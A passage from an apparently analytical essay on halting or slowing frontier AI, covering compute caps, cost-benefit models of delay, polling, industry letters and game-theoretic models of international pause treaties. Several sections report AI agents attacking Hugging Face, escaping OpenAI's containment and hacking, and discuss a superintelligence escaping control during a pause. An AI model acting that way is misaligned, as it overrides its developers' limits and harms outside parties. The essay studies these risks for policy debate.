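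A research cap would slow useful work along with dangerous work, and an exemption for safety research would be as easy to abuse as one from a waiting period. The cap would also weaken as researchers learned to get more from each experiment. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks perplexity is a better guide than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency. A cap is probably the better way to slow companies down while safety tests are poor, but somebody would still have to assess the models to determine when it is safe to speed up again.

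### The GPT-4 line in hindsight

The 2023 open letter asked laboratories not to train anything "more powerful than GPT-4". Which models this would have stopped depends on how power is measured. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train GPT-4. A compute limit at that level would have allowed DeepSeek-V3, which used about a seventh as much, but a limit based on standard tests would have stopped it, because it matched or beat the original GPT-4 on most of them. If the limit had been based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, even GPT-5.2 would have been close to it.

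If governments had enforced the line strictly and indefinitely, they would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, the hacks by Anthropic's models, and the advanced hacking abilities that companies now worry about. People would also have lost the recent results in mathematics and the programming tools that came after GPT-4. The letter requested only a six-month pause, which would have ended in autumn 2023, long before any of this. That pause probably would have delayed the harms and benefits by a few months at most.

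Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models like GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* makes a similar claim about the models of 2026, but for several years of growth instead of decades. Both claims are plausible because businesses adopt AI slowly. But programmers moved quickly to better models when they could, which suggests that GPT-4 was a poor substitute for those models in at least one profession.

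With hindsight, the 2023 line looks at least three years too early for a permanent stop, because the harm so far has been limited and reversible. But a line has to leave a margin for error, and the people who drew this one couldn't know how much margin they had. It would be fairer to judge a stopping point by how much it would have to reduce risk to make the delay worthwhile.

### What a year's delay is worth

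Suppose that advanced AI, if it went well, would end all human deaths. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so a year's delay would cost 60 million lives. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction by an amount Δ, it would save Δ × 8.2 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

Δ = 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73%.

For people now alive, the gains from a year's delay would therefore equal the losses if the delay reduced the risk by about 0.73 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.27%.

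This assumes the largest possible effect on deaths, and counts only people who already exist. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Reduction in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.73 |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.07 |
| AI gives each person it saves 10 more years, while extinction would cost each person 40 | 0.18 |
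| AI ends all deaths, but 100 billion future people also count | 0.06 |

At about 130 million births a year, 100 billion people would be born over about the next 770 years. Someone who cares about a much longer future would accept a delay for an even smaller reduction in risk, while someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who may never exist would use only the first three rows. This disagreement is about ethics, so evidence about AI can't settle it.

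The required reduction would be larger if the estimate included other benefits of AI, which might also make people richer and healthier, or help prevent a pandemic or a war during the year of delay. The figure falls slightly, from 0.73 to about 0.66, if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, because the promised benefits then have only a 90% chance of arriving.

To be worthwhile, a long halt must reduce the risk by much more than a short one. On the first set of assumptions, a ten-year halt must reduce it by about 7.3 percentage points, which is impossible if the risk starts at only 2%. Each further year of research will also probably reduce the risk by less than the year before. If the risk starts at 20% and halves with every five years of research, the first year lowers it by about 2.6 points, and waiting remains worthwhile for ten years. If the risk starts at 2% and falls at the same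 rate, the first year lowers it by only about 0.26 points, so even a one-year halt isn't worthwhile.

Breakthrough Journal questions seemingly precise calculations of catastrophic risk and favors examining the specific ways a catastrophe could happen. The objection applies here because nobody has measured how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, which is probably even harder to estimate than the risk itself. A delay could fail to reduce the risk if researchers made no progress, and could even increase it if the most careful companies waited while others caught up. The calculation can still show what someone must believe to support a particular halt. For instance, a person who puts the risk at 2% and supports a halt of several decades must either expect smaller benefits from AI or care about future generations.

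### Models of the best time to stop

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more elaborate version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people now alive, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would give them 1,400, then building it raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills them exceeds 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence would give them 60 years instead, the threshold would be 33%.

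The figure of 97% also compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. When Bostrom allows for safety to improve during a delay, waiting is often worthwhile, though usually not for long. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, when researchers can study the finished system. Scher and colleagues would stop much earlier, because they fear that a dangerous system might escape control during such a pause, or that someone might steal or misuse it. The choice between these stopping points depends on whether developers could safely contain a finished superintelligence while they studied it, and the attack on Hugging Face suggests that they shouldn't assume they could.

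The economist Charles Jones (2024) compares extinction with economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simplest model, AI makes incomes grow at a rate *g* but carries a risk *δ* of extinction each year. People should stop using it when

*v* = *g* / *δ*,

where *v* is the value they place on a year of life, divided by what they consume in a year. As people become richer they have more to lose, and extra money means less to them, so *v* rises until it is time to stop.

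Jones illustrates this with growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, in which case people should stop when *v* reaches 10. He estimates that *v* is about 6 today. If extra money loses its appeal slowly, people should use AI for about 40 years and accept a total risk of roughly one in three. If it loses its appeal somewhat faster, they should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%. The yearly risk from AI is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much people want to become richer. People would accept greater risks if AI also helped them live longer, because they would then stand to gain years of life as well as money.

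*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly businesses should adopt a technology that might cause harm that is hard to reverse. It finds that adoption should be slow at first and speed up as society learns more about the danger. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly, contrary to the usual argument that large benefits justify haste. Because the paper models adoption rather than development, it supports caution about putting AI into hospitals and banks but is much less relevant to harm that occurs while a company is still building or testing an AI system.

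### Whether the line has to be exact

None of these models identifies the correct stopping point, because each depends on numbers that nobody knows. In the argument from mobile phones, this uncertainty is a reason not to stop anywhere. But people often set useful limits without knowing the ideal one.

In 1974 the United States adopted a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, mainly to save fuel during an oil crisis. Nobody had shown that 55 was better than 54 or 56. But after Congress repealed the limit in 1995, states introduced higher ones, to which Lee Friedman and colleagues (2009) attributed about 12,500 deaths over ten years. Small differences can add up to a large one, so the fact that 56 is hardly worse than 55 doesn't show that drivers need no limit.

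Drug approval also depends on somewhat arbitrary thresholds. Researchers commonly treat a trial result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, but there is no deep reason to choose 5% over 4% or 6%. Regulators sometimes approve harmful drugs and sometimes block or delay useful ones. In 1960, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence, which protected most American families from a drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. But in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the stricter law that followed had done patients more harm, through lost and delayed drugs, than good. Few people conclude from this dispute that companies should be allowed to sell drugs without approval.

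Legislators can raise a speed limit, count the crashes and lower it again, and regulators can withdraw a drug, but correcting a mistaken limit on AI may not be possible. A limit slightly too high would do only slightly more harm if the risk from AI rose smoothly, but it could be fatal if the risk rose suddenly at some unknown level of ability. That possibility is a reason to leave a wide safety margin, although a wider margin means giving up more of the benefits.

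People also disagree much more widely about where to stop AI than about where to set a speed limit. Most people who argue about motorway speed limits would accept a number between 55 and 80 miles per hour, while serious proposals for AI range from a compute limit a thousand times below today's leading models to no limit at all. Vagueness doesn't defeat the case for a stopping point, but the options differ too much to dismiss the choice as a technical detail.

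A law needs clear wording even if the danger has no clear boundary, because companies have to know what would be a crime. One practical solution is to use a precise number to decide which models officials must examine, and to judge whether a model is dangerous only after they have examined it. Scher and colleagues propose this for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which inspectors could approve, watch and pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The lower number only has to be low enough that dangerous models are unlikely to fall below it, so it doesn't have to mark the point where AI becomes dangerous.

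## Whether calls to stop divide people

According to the argument from mobile phones, proposing a point at which to stop AI development would only push people's opinions further apart. If so, even a well-chosen stopping point would be of little use.

A warning that raised everyone's fear of AI by the same amount would leave the public more worried but no more divided. Division grows when groups move apart, for instance when believers become more alarmed and sceptics more dismissive. Most experiments on phone warnings measured only fear, so they are indirect evidence about division.

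### Official advice about phone radiation

Officials sometimes recommend precautions against phone radiation, hoping to calm people. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, found that this can backfire. They gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck a short text stating that existing limits protect the public adequately. Some versions also described a precaution, such as keeping phone masts away from schools. People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who didn't. The effect was small. The published figures imply that the precautions explained only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

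In a second experiment, with 84 people, the added sentence said that local authorities wanted residents to help choose the sites for masts. Readers of that version had less trust that officials were protecting public health, though they didn't feel significantly more threatened. One possible explanation for both results is that the messages seem inconsistent. People may wonder why anyone wants further precautions if the limits are safe, and some may conclude that the limits aren't safe.

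Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2020), in *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*, identified 27 studies of how people react to information about phone radiation. They combined the results on precautions and found that advice to take precautions raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). At that size of effect, a person who has read the advice will be more worried than a person who hasn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the advice had no effect.

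Newer and larger experiments have found even less. In *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) tested 2,169 people in Germany and Greece. Simple tips for reducing exposure made them neither more afraid nor less trusting. The tips made phones seem more dangerous only when people imagined taking no precautions. Adding an explanation of what "precaution" means didn't reassure people, and it raised the perceived risk compared with basic information alone.

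The same team came closer to measuring division in *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025), a separate experiment with 1,448 people. They first asked participants how often they thought about phone radiation. Precautionary advice increased worry among Germans who often thought about it but made no difference to those who rarely did, so it widened the gap between the two groups. The phone argument predicts this, but the pattern did not appear in Greece, or in the Germans' answers about danger and trust, so it may be a coincidence.

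The tone of a warning may affect people more than the fact that one was issued. In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues (2018) sat 137 people in front of a fake Wi-Fi antenna. Those who had read official precautions reported no more symptoms than the others. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, an inaccurate media report about the dangers of Wi-Fi made anxious people more likely to feel symptoms from a fake signal. A dry rule about compute may therefore affect people quite differently from a headline about extinction.

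### Nanotechnology and cultural values

The best-known experiment on whether information about a new technology divides people was about nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Kahan, Braman and colleagues surveyed 1,862 Americans for *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008). About 1,500 read only a short definition, while about 350 also read one paragraph on possible benefits and another on possible risks. Everyone then rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks on a scale from 1 to 4, with higher scores more favourable to nanotechnology.

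Kahan's team also classified people by their values. Hierarchical individualists respect authority and dislike restrictions on markets, while egalitarian communitarians care more about equality and collective responsibility.

| Group | Definition only | With benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
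| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

The average hardly changed, but the two cultural groups moved in opposite directions. This division was real but modest, and a study that looked only at the average would have missed it. The informed groups ended up 0.24 points apart on a scale that spans three points, and the four cultural groups in the informed sample averaged fewer than 100 people each. The difference between the political parties was not statistically significant.

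People also form opinions about a technology before they know much about it. In a study described in a 2009 research brief from Pew Charitable Trusts, about 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% had a view of its risks and benefits from the outset. This fits the mobile phone case, in which people judge a warning by temperament.

The experiment shows that a new technology can divide people, but it is weaker evidence that one will. Kahan and colleagues thought nanotechnology could become as divisive as nuclear power, though they didn't consider this inevitable, and almost two decades later it hasn't happened. Their participants also read balanced information, not a warning or a call to stop, so the study supports the phone argument only by analogy.

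In other work, Kahan found that people who are good with numbers can be the most divided in how they interpret politically sensitive data. Ballarini and Sloman reported in 2017 that they had failed to replicate this finding. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, replies that their study was too small and that its own replication succeeded. This dispute neither confirms nor refutes the nanotechnology result.

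### The attacks on phone masts

Small average effects can hide a few people who react violently. In spring 2020 arsonists attacked dozens of phone masts in Britain, and others damaged masts in the Netherlands. Some people also abused or threatened telephone engineers. Many of the attacks followed a false rumour that 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks, caused or spread COVID-19, though some of the masts didn't carry 5G.

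In *Pylons ablaze* (2020), the psychologists Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 people in Britain. Those who believed the rumour tended to be angrier, and angrier people were more willing to justify violence. A survey like this can't establish that the belief caused the anger, and this one didn't include the arsonists.

The rumour built on an old fear of radiation, so earlier warnings about phones may have made it easier to believe. But those warnings had circulated for nearly 30 years without arson on this scale in Britain. The new elements were a frightening pandemic, a lockdown and a claim that the masts were already killing people. Campaigners who say AI may soon kill everyone should take the possibility of violence seriously, even if polls show that most people react calmly.

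### What the public thinks about AI

Americans have heard prominent warnings about AI since 2023, so if such warnings strongly tended to divide people, the division should be visible by now. In 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but by June 2025 the parties were about level. In February 2026, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* likewise concluded from an Ipsos survey that the two parties held largely the same views.

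This convergence may be temporary. Concern among Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 to 51%, while concern among Republicans had fallen by nine points since 2023. If both trends continue, the parties will diverge again, with Democrats more concerned than Republicans.

For now, majorities of both want caution. The best recent figures on pace come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In the February survey it reports, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it too slow. In May, 71% told the pollster YouGov that AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The difference between 63% and 71% isn't good evidence of a change, because the pollsters used different samples and Pew offered a "not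 sure" option, which 16% chose.

Wording also affects which groups seem most worried. Balara (2025) describes a Fox News poll in which voters chose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, and voters under 30 were more likely to do so than those over 65. But in another Fox News poll, reported in *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, the older voters were more likely to say that the use of AI was moving too quickly. Democrats were more cautious than Republicans in both polls.

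The party gap on specific rules is noticeable but not large. In June 2026, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for regulation, and its choice of question may have helped produce this result. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers some support for the general result from other countries. It surveyed people in seven countries and found broad agreement that AI needs regulation, with no link between that view and being on the left or the right.

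Wanting AI to slow down is different from wanting it to halt, and fewer polls ask about a halt. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute itself wants such a ban. Support for a conditional ban on something that doesn't exist yet doesn't show that people would give up the next version of a product they use. In a poll described in Live Science's *There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle*, 46% of 1,787 readers wanted AI development to stop now, but the readers chose to take part and are probably more interested in the danger than most people.

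Many people who want AI to slow down don't trust the government to do it, which is a further problem for supporters of a halt. Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, though most supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident, perhaps because their side was in power. Neither party has a clear lead on AI. According to The Washington Times (2026), an NBC News poll found that 33% of voters thought both parties were inadequate on the issue and 24% saw little difference between them. In April, 51% said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans would, a gap that Fox News (2026) puts within the margin of error.

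Researchers have also tested whether warnings about extinction make people forget AI's present harms, such as discrimination or false information. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, who found that such warnings increased concern about catastrophes without reducing concern about current harms. That is evidence against a division between people who worry about the future and people who worry about the present, but it doesn't settle whether the two groups compete for funding or legislators' attention.

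There is less evidence on how warnings change opinions about extinction itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave before and after a lecture at Harvard. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and academics did not differ significantly from other attendees. An audience whose average estimate starts at about 50% is not typical, and sceptics may have chosen not to attend.

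All the dated polls above took place before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so they can't show whether that attack, or the warnings company leaders issued afterwards, united or divided people.

### Companies and politicians

The clearest divisions over AI are among the people who build, sell and regulate it. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, summarises two letters published four days apart in July. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft organised the letter, and the 235 signatories included Nvidia and Amazon. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few suppliers creates single points of failure.

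In the second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow automated AI development. Its 1,134 initial signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI endorsed the letter and later signed the open-weights letter. The positions don't strictly contradict each other, but it would be hard to slow a technology while making its most capable versions available to everyone.

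Meta's leaders were divided. The company's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zuckerberg also told the New York Times that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence.

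Commercial interests explain a lot of these divisions, so the warnings may have exposed existing conflicts rather than caused new ones. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers, so all three benefit when more companies can use AI. Anthropic sells access to closed models. It also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, which the open-weights signatories defended as a normal technique. The companies would probably disagree about distillation even without the warnings about extinction.

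Safety warnings still helped to start the July dispute. Willison reads the open-weights letter as an attempt to discourage the government from restricting open models on safety grounds. Commercial interests can't explain everything, since Zuckerberg and his chief scientist disagree despite working for the same company. The warnings seem to have given old rivals a new subject to argue about and also divided some colleagues.

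Congress doesn't divide neatly along party lines on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Two months later Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill requiring developers to submit advanced models for government testing. Demands for an outright pause come mostly from the left. Common Dreams reports that the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, like Sanders and Casar, has called for one and said that it "can't wait until 2027".

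The Trump administration has argued that international rules for AI would hold the United States back in its competition with China. The Next Web suggested in July that this position might be softening, now that frontier models can find and exploit real security flaws. The administration's decision to block one of Anthropic's models is also evidence that Trump's party does not simply oppose limits.

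Campaign money may make the parties' positions harder to change. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who want safeguards. Companies spend on elections over many issues that nobody considers catastrophic, so this spending isn't good evidence about the effect of warnings.

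### Disagreement among people who fear AI

People who agree that AI is dangerous also disagree about what to do. Amodei calls a halt undesirable, while Sanders thinks slowing down isn't enough. When Wang published his warning in November, the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian complained that Wang hadn't said whether Meta would slow down or stop. Common Dreams quotes Fithian as proposing instead to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China. He also wants democratic governments, not companies, to set the agenda.

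Critics outside the campaign also question the sincerity of such calls. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the leaders who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that "they could just stop". The signatories had already acknowledged that no company would slow down alone. That answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it also shows how little the letter committed them to. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejects the shared premise. She thinks there is no risk of superintelligence and the danger comes from the people who control AI.

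Supporters of a halt and of a slowdown often want the same first steps. Lifland would like a halt and also supports waiting periods, and Mowshowitz accepts three of Amodei's five principles. The two sides disagree mainly about what should happen after those steps, so they could still support the same bill. Their quarrels could weaken a campaign, though, if each side spent its time attacking the other.

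### Whether warnings achieve anything else

Warnings can lead to agreement, so the second half of the phone argument, that they produce only division, is wrong as a general rule. The treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals followed a warning that industry disputed for years. In the 1950s the chemist Linus Pauling campaigned against nuclear tests because of radioactive fallout, while Edward Teller argued that the danger was slight and the tests were necessary. Despite the bitter public dispute, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the air, in space and under water, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

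Fear of fallout wasn't the only reason for that treaty, since the Cuban missile crisis had just shown both sides how close they were to war. The treaty also allowed testing to continue underground. But it shows that people can argue fiercely about a warning and still act on part of it. The scientists who disagreed in the 1950s didn't have to change their minds first.

Warnings about AI have so far led to delays at two companies and to several bills, but not to a binding halt. This record is too short to support a firm conclusion. Warnings may fail more often for AI than for fallout, but the usual reason would be that rivals refuse to stop, not that the public has split over whether to believe the warnings.

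The phone argument also depends on the assumption that people would be more united if nobody called for a stop. But AI already divides people in other ways. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March and found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area, while 21% supported them. Among people with jobs, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans were worried about losing work to AI.

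Generations also appear to be divided. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, compared with a drop from 31% to 27% among all adults. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans' views of AI had worsened as their use of it increased. Most people, by contrast, grew more comfortable with mobile phones as they used them.

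A halt would calm only some of these disputes. It might reduce demand for new data centres. It would do less for workers, because employers could keep replacing them with existing models.

### Building a ban on anger over lost jobs

Some supporters of a ban would deliberately use social conflict. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have suggested that preventing small AI accidents could be a mistake, because people may not accept a ban until accidents frighten them. On this view, it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support.

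Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that it is probably wrong to let people be seriously harmed for an uncertain political gain. They add that companies can dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, while a very large one may come too late to help. They share Yudkowsky's worry that there may be no warning accidents.

Sterri and Skjelbred suggest using anger over lost jobs to build support instead. They argue that if AI replaced many workers quickly, trade unions and small businesses in different countries could unite to demand a ban on frontier research, and that mass unemployment would be harder to explain away than an accident. The job losses would have to be rapid, because gradual losses would give governments time to offer concessions, and workers might blame themselves for not learning new skills. So they suggest that people who want a ban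 might have to temporarily support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects.

They recognise that this is ethically dubious and could backfire. Sudden unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, increase tension between countries and give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. They reply that society usually allows firms to replace workers with machines, and that businesses have adopted AI slowly enough to leave room for more automation before chaos threatens. This is a weak defence, because a firm that automates to reduce its costs has a very different aim from a campaigner who wants people to lose their jobs so that they become angry. The plan would also require some campaigners to speed up automation while others led the protests against it. If workers found out, they would have good reason to stop trusting the protest leaders.

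A more practical objection is that dangerous AI could arrive before widespread unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors won't pay for ever more powerful models unless companies first sell products that replace workers. That may have been a reasonable expectation, but investors have kept paying while most jobs have remained, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although there had been no mass unemployment.

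Basing the case for a halt on jobs might not unite people. The gap between the parties is 18 percentage points on worry about losing work to AI, and 12 on support for reviewing advanced models before release. The comparison is rough, because one question measures a personal worry and the other support for a policy. But it gives campaigners some reason to think that a case based on safety would appeal to both parties at least as well as one based on jobs.

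## Whether a halt would hold when rivals can continue

A halt could have strong public support in one country and still fail, because rivals elsewhere might carry on. Fear of this is probably the main reason no leading company has stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to a game in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. The financial stakes are also large, since roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios.

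A law can make all the companies in a country stop together. No authority above governments can do the same to them, so a treaty has to give each government a reason to keep it.

### The race as a game

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assigns illustrative payoffs to the choice facing two countries, a leader and a follower. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
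|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a joint race. But if the follower pauses, the leader gets 3.2 by racing and only 2.5 by pausing, and if the follower races, the leader gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by pausing. The same is true for the follower, so both race and get 1.0 each.

Gan calculates these payoffs by assigning a value of 1 to surviving and 4 to controlling what follows. The countries split the 4 equally unless only one of them races, in which case that country gets all of it. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. A country that races alone therefore has an 80% chance of getting 5, for an expected value of 4, or 3.2 after subtracting the 0.8 for racing.

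The game changes if winning is dangerous. If the risk from a single racer were 35% instead of 20%, the payoff from racing against a paused rival would be 2.45, slightly less than from pausing. Each country would then pause if it trusted the other to do so, but would still race if it expected the other to race. If the risk were above 70% whether one or both countries raced, each would do better to pause whatever its rival did. Persuading governments that nobody can safely win might therefore achieve more than any inspection, but only if both are persuaded.

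Fear of catastrophe can also weaken an agreement to halt. A country deters cheating partly by threatening to resume development if it catches its rival cheating, but the rival won't believe the threat if resuming would be too dangerous. When Gan assumes that a full race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Under that assumption, 6.1 months of safety research lowers the risk enough to make the threat believable.

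Detection helps because a country caught in time gets the payoff of an ordinary race, 1.0, instead of 3.2. If *k* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating pays on average

1.0 × *k* + 3.2 × (1 − *k*).

This falls to 2.5, the payoff from honesty, when *k* is about 32%. Inspectors could therefore miss most secret programmes and cheating would still not be worthwhile. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for in this example.

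### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a joint pause is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

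Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Existing companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. Plan A therefore slows development for its first six years and halts it only in 2035.

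During the pause, people would use huge numbers of expert-level AI systems to work on alignment. They would not have to trust these systems completely, because the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. OpenAI failed to contain its agents in July, which suggests that these barriers would need to be much better than today's. Scher and colleagues also doubt that early human-level systems could solve alignment quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance but be more dangerous to build.

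The AI Futures Project thinks China would agree, partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. That gain depends on the terms. A ceiling that rises for both countries could produce a tie, but an immediate freeze would leave China behind. In Gan's model, a follower that expects a smaller share of control has less to gain from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. The United States would worry about a tie because it would be giving up its lead.

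The agreement also can't last indefinitely. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of the nuclear arms treaties START and New START, which held for decades but did not outlast the war in Ukraine. Cheaper chips and better training methods would also make dangerous AI easier to build in secret over time. He therefore wants the work finished within a decade or two. But *AI 2040* would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. These aims conflict because the agreement would be weakest during the extra years researchers needed.

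### Why time works against a pause

Gan tries to estimate how quickly a pause would weaken. In his model, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader, but this help fades as the follower catches up and has less left to copy.

The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without being overtaken. If it spent that year on safety research, the worldwide chance of catastrophe would fall from 80% to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. A joint pause can last longer, though, and two years would reduce the chance to 7%. These results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the follower instead went on to finish as well, even a two-year joint pause would leave a 79% chance of catastrophe.

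Slowing down unilaterally can also increase the overall risk. In one simulation, the leader limited its monthly risk, which cut the danger from its own AI but raised the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The limit slowed the leader mostly near the end, when AI was most dangerous, which gave the follower time to catch up. This is a good reason to judge a domestic capability threshold by more than its effect on domestic companies.

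During a joint pause, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same while their computing power grows. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A country that began cheating after two years would do research four times as fast as it could at the start, so it would reach the frozen frontier much faster and inspectors would have less time to catch it.

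| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Detection rate needed, per month | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

At a detection rate of 0.0319 a month, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a secret programme. Neither country would pay for a rate above about 0.0556, because monitoring would then cost more than the country gained from cooperating. The required rate passes that limit in month 18.9, when a secret programme needs 6.89 months to catch up. From then on, neither country has enough reason to keep the agreement.

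Several things would change that date. If the follower had to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation would become safer and the agreement could last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, but doubling the cost would prevent it from starting. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

An agreement is also harder to sustain between countries with similar resources. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement to hold at the ordinary cost of monitoring. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could therefore make a pause easier to maintain, though they might also make China less willing to negotiate one.

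The general argument is more convincing than the dates. Gan says that the values he gives to survival and control aren't based on evidence, and he doesn't present month 18.9 as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. He also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrank too, the agreement could last only until month 12.4.

An even more important assumption is that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In the model's three-year pause, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If finishing first is what counts, the follower would gain little by cheating. The model's pause also begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, long before the level at which Plan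 A would stop, so its dates don't apply directly to Plan A's five-year pause.

### Checking chips and data centres

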